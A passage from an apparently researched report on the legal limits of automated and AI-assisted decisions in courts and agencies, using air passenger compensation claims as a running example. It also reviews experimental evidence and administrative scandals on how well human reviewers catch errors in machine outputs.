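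Germany and Spain handle even unanswered claims differently. German courts normally treat a defendant's silence as an admission of the facts alleged, so the judge checks only whether those facts justify the claim. In Spain, silence is generally not an admission, so someone still has to assess whether the passenger has proved her case.

Spain's judicial council, which governs the country's judges, has issued a separate instruction, 2/2026, on the AI systems that judges use in their work. Julià-Pijoan cites it among several documents that rule out replacing the judge. Using a language model to draft a judgment for the passenger to Greece is therefore an assisted act, however simple her claim looks.

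Julià-Pijoan also regards programming an automated procedural act as a form of rule-making. Whoever translates the statute into code has to settle questions that the statute leaves open, such as what counts as a complete claim. In Spain, procedural law is a matter for the central state, so Julià-Pijoan concludes that the regions, which run much of the courts' technology, may not settle these questions on their own.

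### Authorities that decide without an official

Authorities have more freedom than courts because no constitutional rule reserves their decisions for judges. Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose between several lawful results, and a margin of assessment when the courts accept its evaluation within certain limits, as they do with some examination marks.

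The second condition rules out automation where the law leaves a choice to the authority, but not for every question that software answers badly. Whether an airline took "all reasonable measures" is a vague question, but a court can review the answer in full, so the standard gives an authority no margin of assessment. If an authority had to decide such claims, section 35a would not prevent the legislature from letting software answer that question.

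The protection therefore comes from the first condition, which requires a lawmaker to decide that a particular kind of decision is suitable for automation. An authority cannot rely on section 35a alone, however well its software performs. Section 24 of the same Act also requires an authority using automatic means to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would not pick up. This duty would be hard to fulfil if the form had no field for such facts.

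German tax and social security law have their own rules, which allow fully automated decisions as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. These rules do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. This moves the problem to the filter that selects cases for officials.

None of these provisions authorises an automated judgment, because a judgment is not an administrative act. They also have little direct effect on German air passengers, because the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal aviation authority, can penalise airlines for breaking the rules but does not award passengers compensation. For passenger claims, Section 35a is mainly useful as a model of what a legislature would have to regulate if it wanted an authority to take them over.

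The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the data protection rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision by machine alone only if a contract required it, the person consented or a law authorised it. The Act generally permits such decisions unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health information. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and allow them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

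A decision is automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a signature alone should not take a decision outside these rules. The Act does not specify how much an official must read or know, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision. It also lets the minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The minister could use this power to set a demanding standard or to approve a fairly superficial check.

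A British authority's power to decide must come from legislation other than data protection law. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, expressly allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. If a statute gives a decision to "an officer" and does not mention computers, an authority should ask for an amendment before automating the decision.

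### Canada's impact levels

Canada regulates automation in the federal administration according to its consequences. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to complete a questionnaire before they use a system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Typical effect of the decision | May the system make the final decision? |
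|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | No, a person must make it |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | No, a person must make it |

Higher levels also bring stricter duties, for example on outside review and explanations. A decision on a $400 claim for a late flight would probably belong at level I or II. A decision on a complaint about an airline's refusal to carry a wheelchair could have more serious effects, even though the same agency receives both complaints. An authority should therefore assess the two kinds of complaint separately instead of calculating one score for "air travel".

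This system requires an assessment of how a mistake would affect the person, a question that section 35a leaves to the legislature. Its weakness is that the federal body fills in the questionnaire about its own project. The directive is also an internal policy and cannot replace a statute. Under the Canadian procedure for air travel complaints, an officer decides the complaint when mediation fails, so a low impact score alone would not allow the agency to remove the officer from that decision.

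### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

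A public authority will normally need the third exception. A statute that satisfies section 35a can also meet this requirement if it protects the people affected. Consent is a poor basis because a person who depends on the authority's decision can hardly refuse freely.

Article 22 protects only natural persons. It covers a passenger who claims 400 euros in her own name, but not the airline or a claims company that has bought her claim. Two passengers from the same flight can therefore have different protection, depending on whether they signed a mandate or an assignment. A court can avoid this difference by giving all parties the same safeguards.

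The case law does not support reading "solely" to exclude every decision that a person signs. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender decided. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

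*SCHUFA* is relevant to any authority that buys an assessment from a supplier. Suppose a company's software gives each passenger claim a probability of success, and officials reject nearly every claim below 20 percent. The score might then count as the decision, even though an official signs each rejection. *SCHUFA* applies less clearly to a draft that a court produces with its own software. The court holds both the draft and the file, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court of Justice is smaller.

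In that situation, the reviewer's actions matter more. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic, and applied Article 22. A court or authority that relies on human review should therefore be able to prove that its reviewers really examined the cases.

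A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

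The Court suggested that it may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. This would work well for flight delays. If the program had read a UTC arrival time as Greek local time, a useful explanation would state that the program used 14:40 as the passenger's arrival time and that an arrival at 17:40 would have led to 400 euros. She could then see the mistake at once, whereas a description of the model's architecture would not help her.

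The GDPR also applies to courts, but it is harder to enforce against them. To protect judicial independence, data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, a term the Court of Justice interprets broadly. National law can restrict certain data protection rights for the same reason. A passenger who thinks software wrote her judgment may therefore have to raise this on appeal, if the law allows appeals in disputes about 400 euros.

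In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would make some decisions under contracts easier to automate, so an authority should check the current text before relying on older guidance.

### What makes a court system high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates systems according to their purpose. One of its recitals states that the final decision must remain a human activity, but its list of prohibited practices does not include automated judgments. Any prohibition of a "robot judge" therefore has to come from national law, such as Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law.

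The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. In *Grundlagenpapier 2026*, the court presidents therefore exclude calculation programs and simple case databases, but count Frauke, MAKI and OLGA as AI systems because they use machine learning.

If a system does use AI, the next step is to check Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. One entry covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, which may include those used by the out-of-court bodies that handle passenger complaints. It does not cover software that the parties use. A claims company can generate a thousand statements of claim, and an airline a thousand defences,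 without either program being high-risk under this entry. The court's program for comparing those documents may be high-risk.

The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. According to the draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot take the system out of Annex III. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a judge to approve every output.

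Article 6(3) of the Act does exempt systems that do not materially influence the decision. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text without changing its outcome.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
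- It prepares an assessment, for example by indexing or linking documents.

The exemption is not available if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour. Calculating a flight delay is not profiling, but predicting which passengers will give up if the court asks for another document almost certainly is.

The draft contains examples that come close to the German programs.

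| Function | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Extracting the names and roles of parties for court staff | Exempt, if it falls under Annex III at all |
| Sorting new claims by area of law | Exempt |
| Building a timeline from the evidence, with references | Outside Annex III |
| Extracting facts from similar claims and grouping them | May be exempt if the system does nothing else |
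| Selecting precedents on the basis of the facts in a case | High-risk |
| Grouping facts, finding similar rulings and suggesting text modules | High-risk as a whole |
| Drafting small-claims decisions from case data and templates | High-risk, with no exemption |

The last example closely resembles the pilot in Erding. If the Erding software uses AI, it will be hard to argue that the software is not high-risk. The combination of grouping, searching and suggesting text modules is very similar to MAKI. The European Commission would assess such a system as a whole, so a developer could not get an exemption by splitting it into modules that look harmless individually.

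KAI in Königs Wusterhausen is harder to classify. A judge who enters "air traffic control" and receives older rulings is using a search engine, which the draft does not treat as high-risk. If the program read the current pleadings and selected the rulings that fit, it would be helping to apply the law to the case. A small change in the search function could therefore make the system high-risk.

The draft also narrows a dispute among German lawyers about tools that extract facts from the parties' submissions and mark them as disputed or undisputed. The court presidents describe the status of these tools as unsettled. Under the draft, extracting and grouping facts can be preparatory, but the narrow-task exemption does not cover value judgments about data, such as labelling documents "useful" or "less useful". Marking a fact as disputed can require a similar judgment, for instance if an airline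 denies the length of a delay only in vague terms. A program that sorts passenger claims into a pile marked "extraordinary circumstances likely" raises the same problem, because this involves assessing the airline's defence.

The guidelines are a draft and do not bind anyone. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that consultation would end on 23 July and that the final version was due by the end of 2026. The examples could still change, but a court would take a considerable risk by building a drafting tool on the assumption that they will be removed.

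### Duties and dates

High-risk status imposes duties on a system's provider and deployer but does not prohibit the system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name; the deployer uses it. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can supervise it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

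Article 26 requires a court, as the deployer, to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the court must also tell them that it is in use. Article 27 requires the court to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

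In the court presidents' view, the deployer is the state, its justice administration or the court, depending on how they organise the project. The individual judge is normally not the deployer. A judge might become responsible as a deployer by using a system against express instructions, provided that the employer has taken steps to ensure that staff follow them. A ministry therefore cannot pass its duties on to judges just by giving them access to a system and warning them to be careful.

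The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

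Systems already in use may have longer to comply under a grace period in the AI Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies the scope of this grace period. Under the 2024 text, older systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030. A court should not rush a drafting tool into service before December 2027 to gain this extra time. A significant design change can end the grace period for many systems, and a program for air passenger claims will need changes when the reformed passenger regulation starts to apply in October 2027, some six weeks before the high-risk rules.

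The postponement affects only the AI Act. German judges must already decide their own cases, and Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to automated decisions.

### Four systems under the same rules

The passenger's claim for 400 euros shows how the answers vary with the software. The table assumes that German law applies and, for the AI Act, that a court uses the software.

| System | German court | German authority | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
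|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator for distance and delay | Lawful as an aid | Lawful as an aid | No, since a person decides | Outside the Act if people wrote all its rules |
| Text-module tool | Lawful if judges are free not to use it | Lawful as an aid | No, if a person chooses the result first | Outside the Act if rule-based, high-risk if AI suggests the modules |
| Proposed decision | Lawful only if the judge reaches an independent view | Lawful without section 35a if an official really decides | Yes, if the review is a formality | High-risk if it uses AI |
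| Automated decision | Unlawful for judgments | Requires a legal basis and no discretion or margin of assessment | Yes, so a law must authorise it | High-risk if it uses AI, otherwise outside the Act |

A calculator stays in the first row only if someone enters the figures or a fixed rule copies them from a database. If a language model extracts the arrival time from the airline's letter, the combined system contains AI, but it may still be exempt if the model only extracts data. If the system also proposes that the airline must pay, the exemption no longer applies, even though the calculation has not changed.

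A text-module tool used only after the judge has decided the outcome protects the judge's independence better than one that first suggests an outcome, but it may still be high-risk. The Commission's draft lists AI that generates the reasons for a judgment as high-risk, and writing new reasons goes further than improving a text the judge has already completed. A rule that inserts a fixed paragraph for each outcome avoids this problem because it does not use AI.

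Whether a proposed decision is lawful depends most on how the judge uses it in practice. If the judge reads the airline's exhibits and forms an independent view, German law probably permits the draft. If the judge approves it without doing so, there is a strong argument that the software made the decision, in breach of Article 92 and possibly Article 22. The AI Act classification is the same in both cases, so a certificate that the system complies with the Act would not show that the judgments are lawful.

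A rule-based program that rejects a claim without any human involvement needs no risk management under the AI Act because it is not an AI system, even though a language model that only suggests wording to a judge may need full risk management. Julià-Pijoan criticises the lack of specific rules for automated procedural acts in Spain and calls for stronger safeguards in their design and operation.

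Other areas of law can fill part of the gap. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court granted the foundation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for discounted electricity. BOSCO applies fixed rules, and the court relied on the public's right to information instead of the AI Act. A legislature that authorises rule-based decisions should not make people sue for such access. It can require the authority to publish the rules, test them before use and record which version it applied in each case.

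## What happens when people check machine decisions

The legal limits on proposed decisions protect people only if a reviewer can tell when the machine's result is wrong. Researchers have tested how well law students, benefits advisers, police officers and others can do this. The results vary so much by task that a single figure for how well human oversight works would have little meaning.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

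The closest parallel to an unanswered passenger claim that has been tested comes from debt collection. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 percent of alleged debtors respond to the suit, and the court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments against them. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per file to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without AI. Human reviewers, working under time pressure, had let many errors through. In 4 percent of the cases, a defect such as an expired limitation period should have prevented the judgment altogether. In 10 percent the sum was too high, and in 32 percent the creditor should have had to correct the papers first.

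The team then built an assistant for the reviewers. For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the relevant pages, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables. Ordinary code searches the original file for each passage and discards any it cannot find. The model then uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the evidence. The code check prevents the model from citing an invented quotation, but the model can still misread a real one.

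After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were, on average, 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 12.8 seconds faster per requirement. Over seven requirements, that saves about a minute and a half per file. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
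|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and limitation period | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the gain came from the software. On the first four requirements, students using the assistant scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone, and on the last they scored two points lower. They caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations where unassisted students had been right.

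Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many faulty cases get through. In 18 of the reviewed cases, the creditor's request did not match the complaint. Students without the assistant found 11 of these and students with it found 17, though the assisted students also rejected slightly more requests that were sound. Each group missed three of the six faulty chains of ownership. Of the 11 cases with a defect that should have ruled out judgment, students found eight without the assistant and nine with it. The experiment is good evidence that such a tool saves time and improves routine checks, but only weak evidence about its effect on rare, serious defects.

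Much of this should carry over to unanswered air passenger claims. Checking a payment date against a highlighted line is very similar to checking an arrival time against a flight record, and a faulty chain of ownership is similar to a faulty assignment to a claims company. However, the students had ten minutes per file and a checklist, while the court's staff have four minutes and no standard checklist. Nobody has yet shown that people still benefit when they work at the court's pace.

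### Benefits advisers, adjudicators and judges

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how the quality of a chatbot's advice affects caseworkers' answers. They gave 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 answered without the chatbot, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance so that they could control the chatbot's accuracy.

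| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The caseworkers accepted some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds, so many gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right. On hard questions, they scored only 65 percent even when every suggestion was correct. A caseworker who copied every answer from the best chatbots would have scored about 20 points above the average.

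These caseworkers had to answer without looking anything up, whereas a judge deciding a passenger claim has the file. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the danger when the question is a flight's arrival time, which the judge can check in seconds. It may be a better guide when the question is whether the airline took "all reasonable measures", because the file doesn't contain the answer and the judge has to decide how far to trust a plausible draft.

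Users' opinions of a tool are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system with Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. The system suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. The officials rated it highly, and the results were much better than in historical cases. But in a randomised trial, officials using the system were no better or faster than colleagues without it, although their work may have become more uniform.

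If Colorado had compared only old files with new ones, it would have mistakenly reported a success. A German court could easily make the same mistake if it introduced a drafting tool and compared this year's judgments with last year's, when the judges may have been busier or the cases harder.

The largest experiment with judges did show a gain. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. A district with the median share of judges in the first group resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent.

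The paper treats a slight fall in the appeal rate as a sign that quality did not suffer. For small claims this is weak evidence, since hardly anyone appeals over 250 euros and wrong judgments can go unchallenged. The experiment did not test whether judges noticed the assistant's errors. Its findings on training are more useful to courts. Judges who had learned to use the assistant used it four times as much as those who had taken only the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions and more often had it summarise or improve text, where the results are easier to check.

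### Selective deference

Earlier findings are less encouraging. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants who saw a computer's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not judge how accurate the score was, and the score influenced their predictions differently for black and white defendants.

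Later research has questioned whether such participants resemble officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies finding automation bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The four studies it lists that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice in an identification task 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public.

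Even the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent would lead to many wrong judgments if judges adopted wrong drafts that often. The court in Cologne received 12,562 suits in six months. If software drafted a wrong result in 5 percent of them, reviewers would adopt about 52 of those results at the cadets' rate and 114 at the public's rate. Nobody knows the rate for judges reviewing these files, so a court should not assume either rate.

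In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on evaluating teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted the advice. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no general deference to the algorithm, and the teacher's minority status no longer made participants more likely to accept a negative prediction. The researchers suspected that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

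*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Relying on intuition helps when it is right and the software is wrong, but if both are wrong in the same way, the officer becomes more confident in the error.

Passengers' ethnicity should rarely matter in a claim about a delayed flight, but judges may have views about airlines, claims companies or particular excuses. A judge who thinks airlines usually cite air traffic control as a pretext will readily accept a draft that rejects that defence. A test that checks only whether judges correct drafts they dislike would not detect this readiness to accept drafts they agree with.

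### How reviewers come to miss errors

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure or result seen first. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several studies that found it in professional judges. In experiments where participants judged simulated criminal defendants, wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced accuracy most when participants saw it before making up their own minds. The Palma judge runs this risk by opening a proposed decision before reading the airline's letter.

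Reviewers may also stop looking once they have found something that supports the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Court software can easily make rejecting a draft more work than accepting it, if reviewers can adopt the draft with one click but must write new reasons to reject it.

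Links to evidence make a wrong citation easier to find, but they can also lead reviewers to check only the linked documents. For example, a draft might award 400 euros and link to a booking and a flight record, both correct. A reviewer could check both links and approve the draft without opening the attachment proving that the airline has already paid. Such an omission is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

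Time pressure makes these problems worse. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the time available. A reviewer with sixty files and an eight-hour day has 480 minutes. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the files require 900 minutes, so the reviewer can either examine 32 of them properly or give all of them too little attention. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are on average less likely to be valid.

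Naito also argues that hiring cannot keep up for long if the workload grows at a compound rate. With constant staff, capacity runs out after ln(C/VL) / ln(1 + g) years, where C/VL is the initial ratio of capacity to work and g is the annual growth rate. German passenger suits doubled in five years, which is about 15 percent a year, so a court that began with 50 percent spare capacity would use it up in just under three years. The formula fits passenger claims only for a while, because the number of late flights limits them, whereas generative AI lets people produce patent applications almost without limit. German suits fell in the first half of 2026.

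Fear of blame is a plausible reason for adopting machine decisions, but it is much harder to demonstrate. A judge who rejects a correct draft bears the blame alone, but one who adopts a wrong draft can share it with the software and every colleague who did the same. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students who had to answer for their accuracy in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of this kind. So accountability can help if it covers wrongly adopted results as well as wrongly rejected ones. Roosevelt Institute (2025) warns of a less useful kind of accountability, in which AI tools increase public workers' individual responsibility while devaluing their skills, but it measures neither effect.

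There is some evidence of lost skill, but it comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Judges who review only drafts might similarly become worse at finding an unusual argument in a raw file, but establishing this would take years.

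### Three administrative failures

Experiments show whether a person notices a wrong answer in a single case. Three scandals in benefits administration also raise the question of what people could have changed if they had noticed the errors.

| | Software | Legal rule | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated averages as instructed | Treated an average as proof of debt, which was unlawful | Ignored warnings and made recipients disprove the debt |
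| Michigan | Treated mismatches and silence as signs of fraud | Required intent, which the system did not establish | Issued findings without adequate notice or checks |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Selected people for checks, using nationality among other data | Courts accepted repayment of the full sum for small errors | Treated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters |

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used annual income data from the tax office to look for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the software divided the annual figure by 26. Someone who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half, would have an average income of 500 dollars a fortnight. The software would flag thirteen fortnights of undeclared income, although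 the person had reported everything correctly.

The software did the arithmetic correctly, but its instructions were wrong, so a reviewer who checked whether it had followed them would have approved every one of these debts. Before automation, staff usually looked into such mismatches, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips, sometimes years later.

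Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law. Compliance officers also complained, and in 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the method. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. The following year it promised to refund about 720 million Australian dollars.

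Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. If an employer's records did not match a worker's statements, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. If the worker did not answer within ten days, the system could decide by itself that the worker had committed fraud. Magesh and colleagues report more than 20,000 false accusations, and some people faced fines as high as $100,000.

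That number matches an early, partial review. The agency's fuller review, completed in 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 findings made without human involvement, 85 percent were wrong. Of the 22,589 in which staff played some part, 44 percent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong.

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but their involvement may not have caused the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so staff may have received those with clearer evidence of fraud. Even if their involvement did cause the whole difference, more than four in ten of the findings they took part in were wrong. "Some involvement" could mean anything from investigating a case to handling one step of it, so a court should record what its reviewers did.

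**The Dutch childcare benefits affair.** From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), whether an applicant had Dutch nationality was one of the risk factors, and the officials received no information about why a score was high. They therefore had to check files marked as suspicious without knowing what problem to look for.

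The consequences for parents depended mainly on law and management. A parent who failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also stopped payments to all the parents at certain childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud. Better software would have selected different parents for these checks but would not have made the penalties proportionate.

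Robodebt is the most serious warning for air passenger claims, because even careful reviewers may misunderstand the law in the same way as the people who designed the program. Until October 2026, reviewers would have been right to approve drafts that followed the General Court's ruling on air traffic control. Catching such errors requires someone with the power to stop the program for all cases.

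The Michigan case is less directly applicable to passenger claims. An airline that ignores a claim usually has a legal department and has received the papers from a court, so deciding against it by default is much safer than treating an unemployed person's silence as fraud. The same risk arises if a court rejects a passenger's claim because she did not answer an electronic message. The Dutch risk score resembles the pile marked "extraordinary circumstances likely", which gives a judge a suspicion without the reasons for it.

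### Can a human in the loop make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. Such rules protect people only if reviewers can correct the algorithm, and the evidence Green reviewed suggests that reviewers mostly cannot. An agency can still point to its reviewers to justify a system that would otherwise be unacceptable, and blame them when the system fails. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his description of oversight policies as "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before it adopts a system.

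The legal part of this argument is strong. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, having a human reviewer does not exempt a high-risk system, and in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself fall under the rules on automated decisions even when a lender formally makes the decision. The empirical part is less convincing now than in 2022, because the Los Angeles experiment shows that people can catch most of a system's errors when each recommendation comes with evidence they can check quickly. The experiment supports human oversight of that kind of task, and a court applying Green's test could use this result.

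Wilson and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI working together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did worse than that in decision tasks but better in creative ones. They also did worse when the AI alone outperformed the people, and better when it did not. Wilson and colleagues conclude that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

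As a program improves, people working with it can become more accurate even while they fall further behind the program alone. On the food stamp questions, the caseworkers' accuracy rose from 57 to 76 percent as the chatbot improved, while the best chatbots alone were almost always right. The meta-analysis still gives courts a reason to ask whether review of a very accurate program adds anything. Reviewing a flight distance probably doesn't, and the reviewer's time is better spent on the airline's defence.

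Some people would accept nominal review if the software makes fewer errors than judges. Naito replies that where errors do severe harm, the absolute number of failures matters, and it can rise if volume grows faster than accuracy. This reply is weaker for a 400-euro claim than for a patent or a medical diagnosis. A stronger objection is that nominal review is dishonest. If a legislature thinks software should decide unanswered claims, it should say so and provide a way to object, instead of paying judges to sign results they have not examined.

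*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticises the usual way of dividing work between people and machines. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see something an algorithm does badly, such as recognising exceptional circumstances, and add a person to do it. But the combination has problems that neither the person nor the machine would have alone.

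A court that assigns lookups and calculations to software and evaluations to judges can run into this problem. Suppose the program misreads a UTC arrival time and reports a delay of 40 minutes. The judge who was supposed to assess the storm never sees the file, because a delay that short leaves nothing to evaluate. If the program instead overlooks one of the airline's exhibits, the judge may carefully assess the airline's measures on an incomplete record. Dividing the work this way is still sensible, but the court has to test how the software passes cases and information to the judge, as well as how each performs its own tasks.

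The three authors disagree about how much to trust algorithms and take no position on whether a person or a machine should decide. They want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do. Besides correcting errors, a person may give legitimate reasons for the decision, take responsibility for it, treat the people affected with respect, or deliberately slow the process down.

These roles need different working conditions. A judge who takes responsibility for a default judgment against an airline needs the power to refuse it, and one who is supposed to find errors also needs the file and enough time to read it. If the review is meant to make a passenger feel heard, the reviewer has to communicate with her, however many mistakes the reviewer catches.

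## Organising supervision and measuring whether it works

Even a court that gives its reviewers enough power, information and time needs to know how many errors they find, and it cannot take that figure from the literature. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Each court therefore has to measure its own reviewers, which is much easier if it plans the measurement before launching the system.

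### Before the first live case

The court should first put the reviewer's power to reject a proposal in writing. The German court presidents suggest an internal rule that staff must check each result independently and discard it if they have doubts. The Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which allow judges to depart from AI suggestions without specific justification and to opt out of them altogether.

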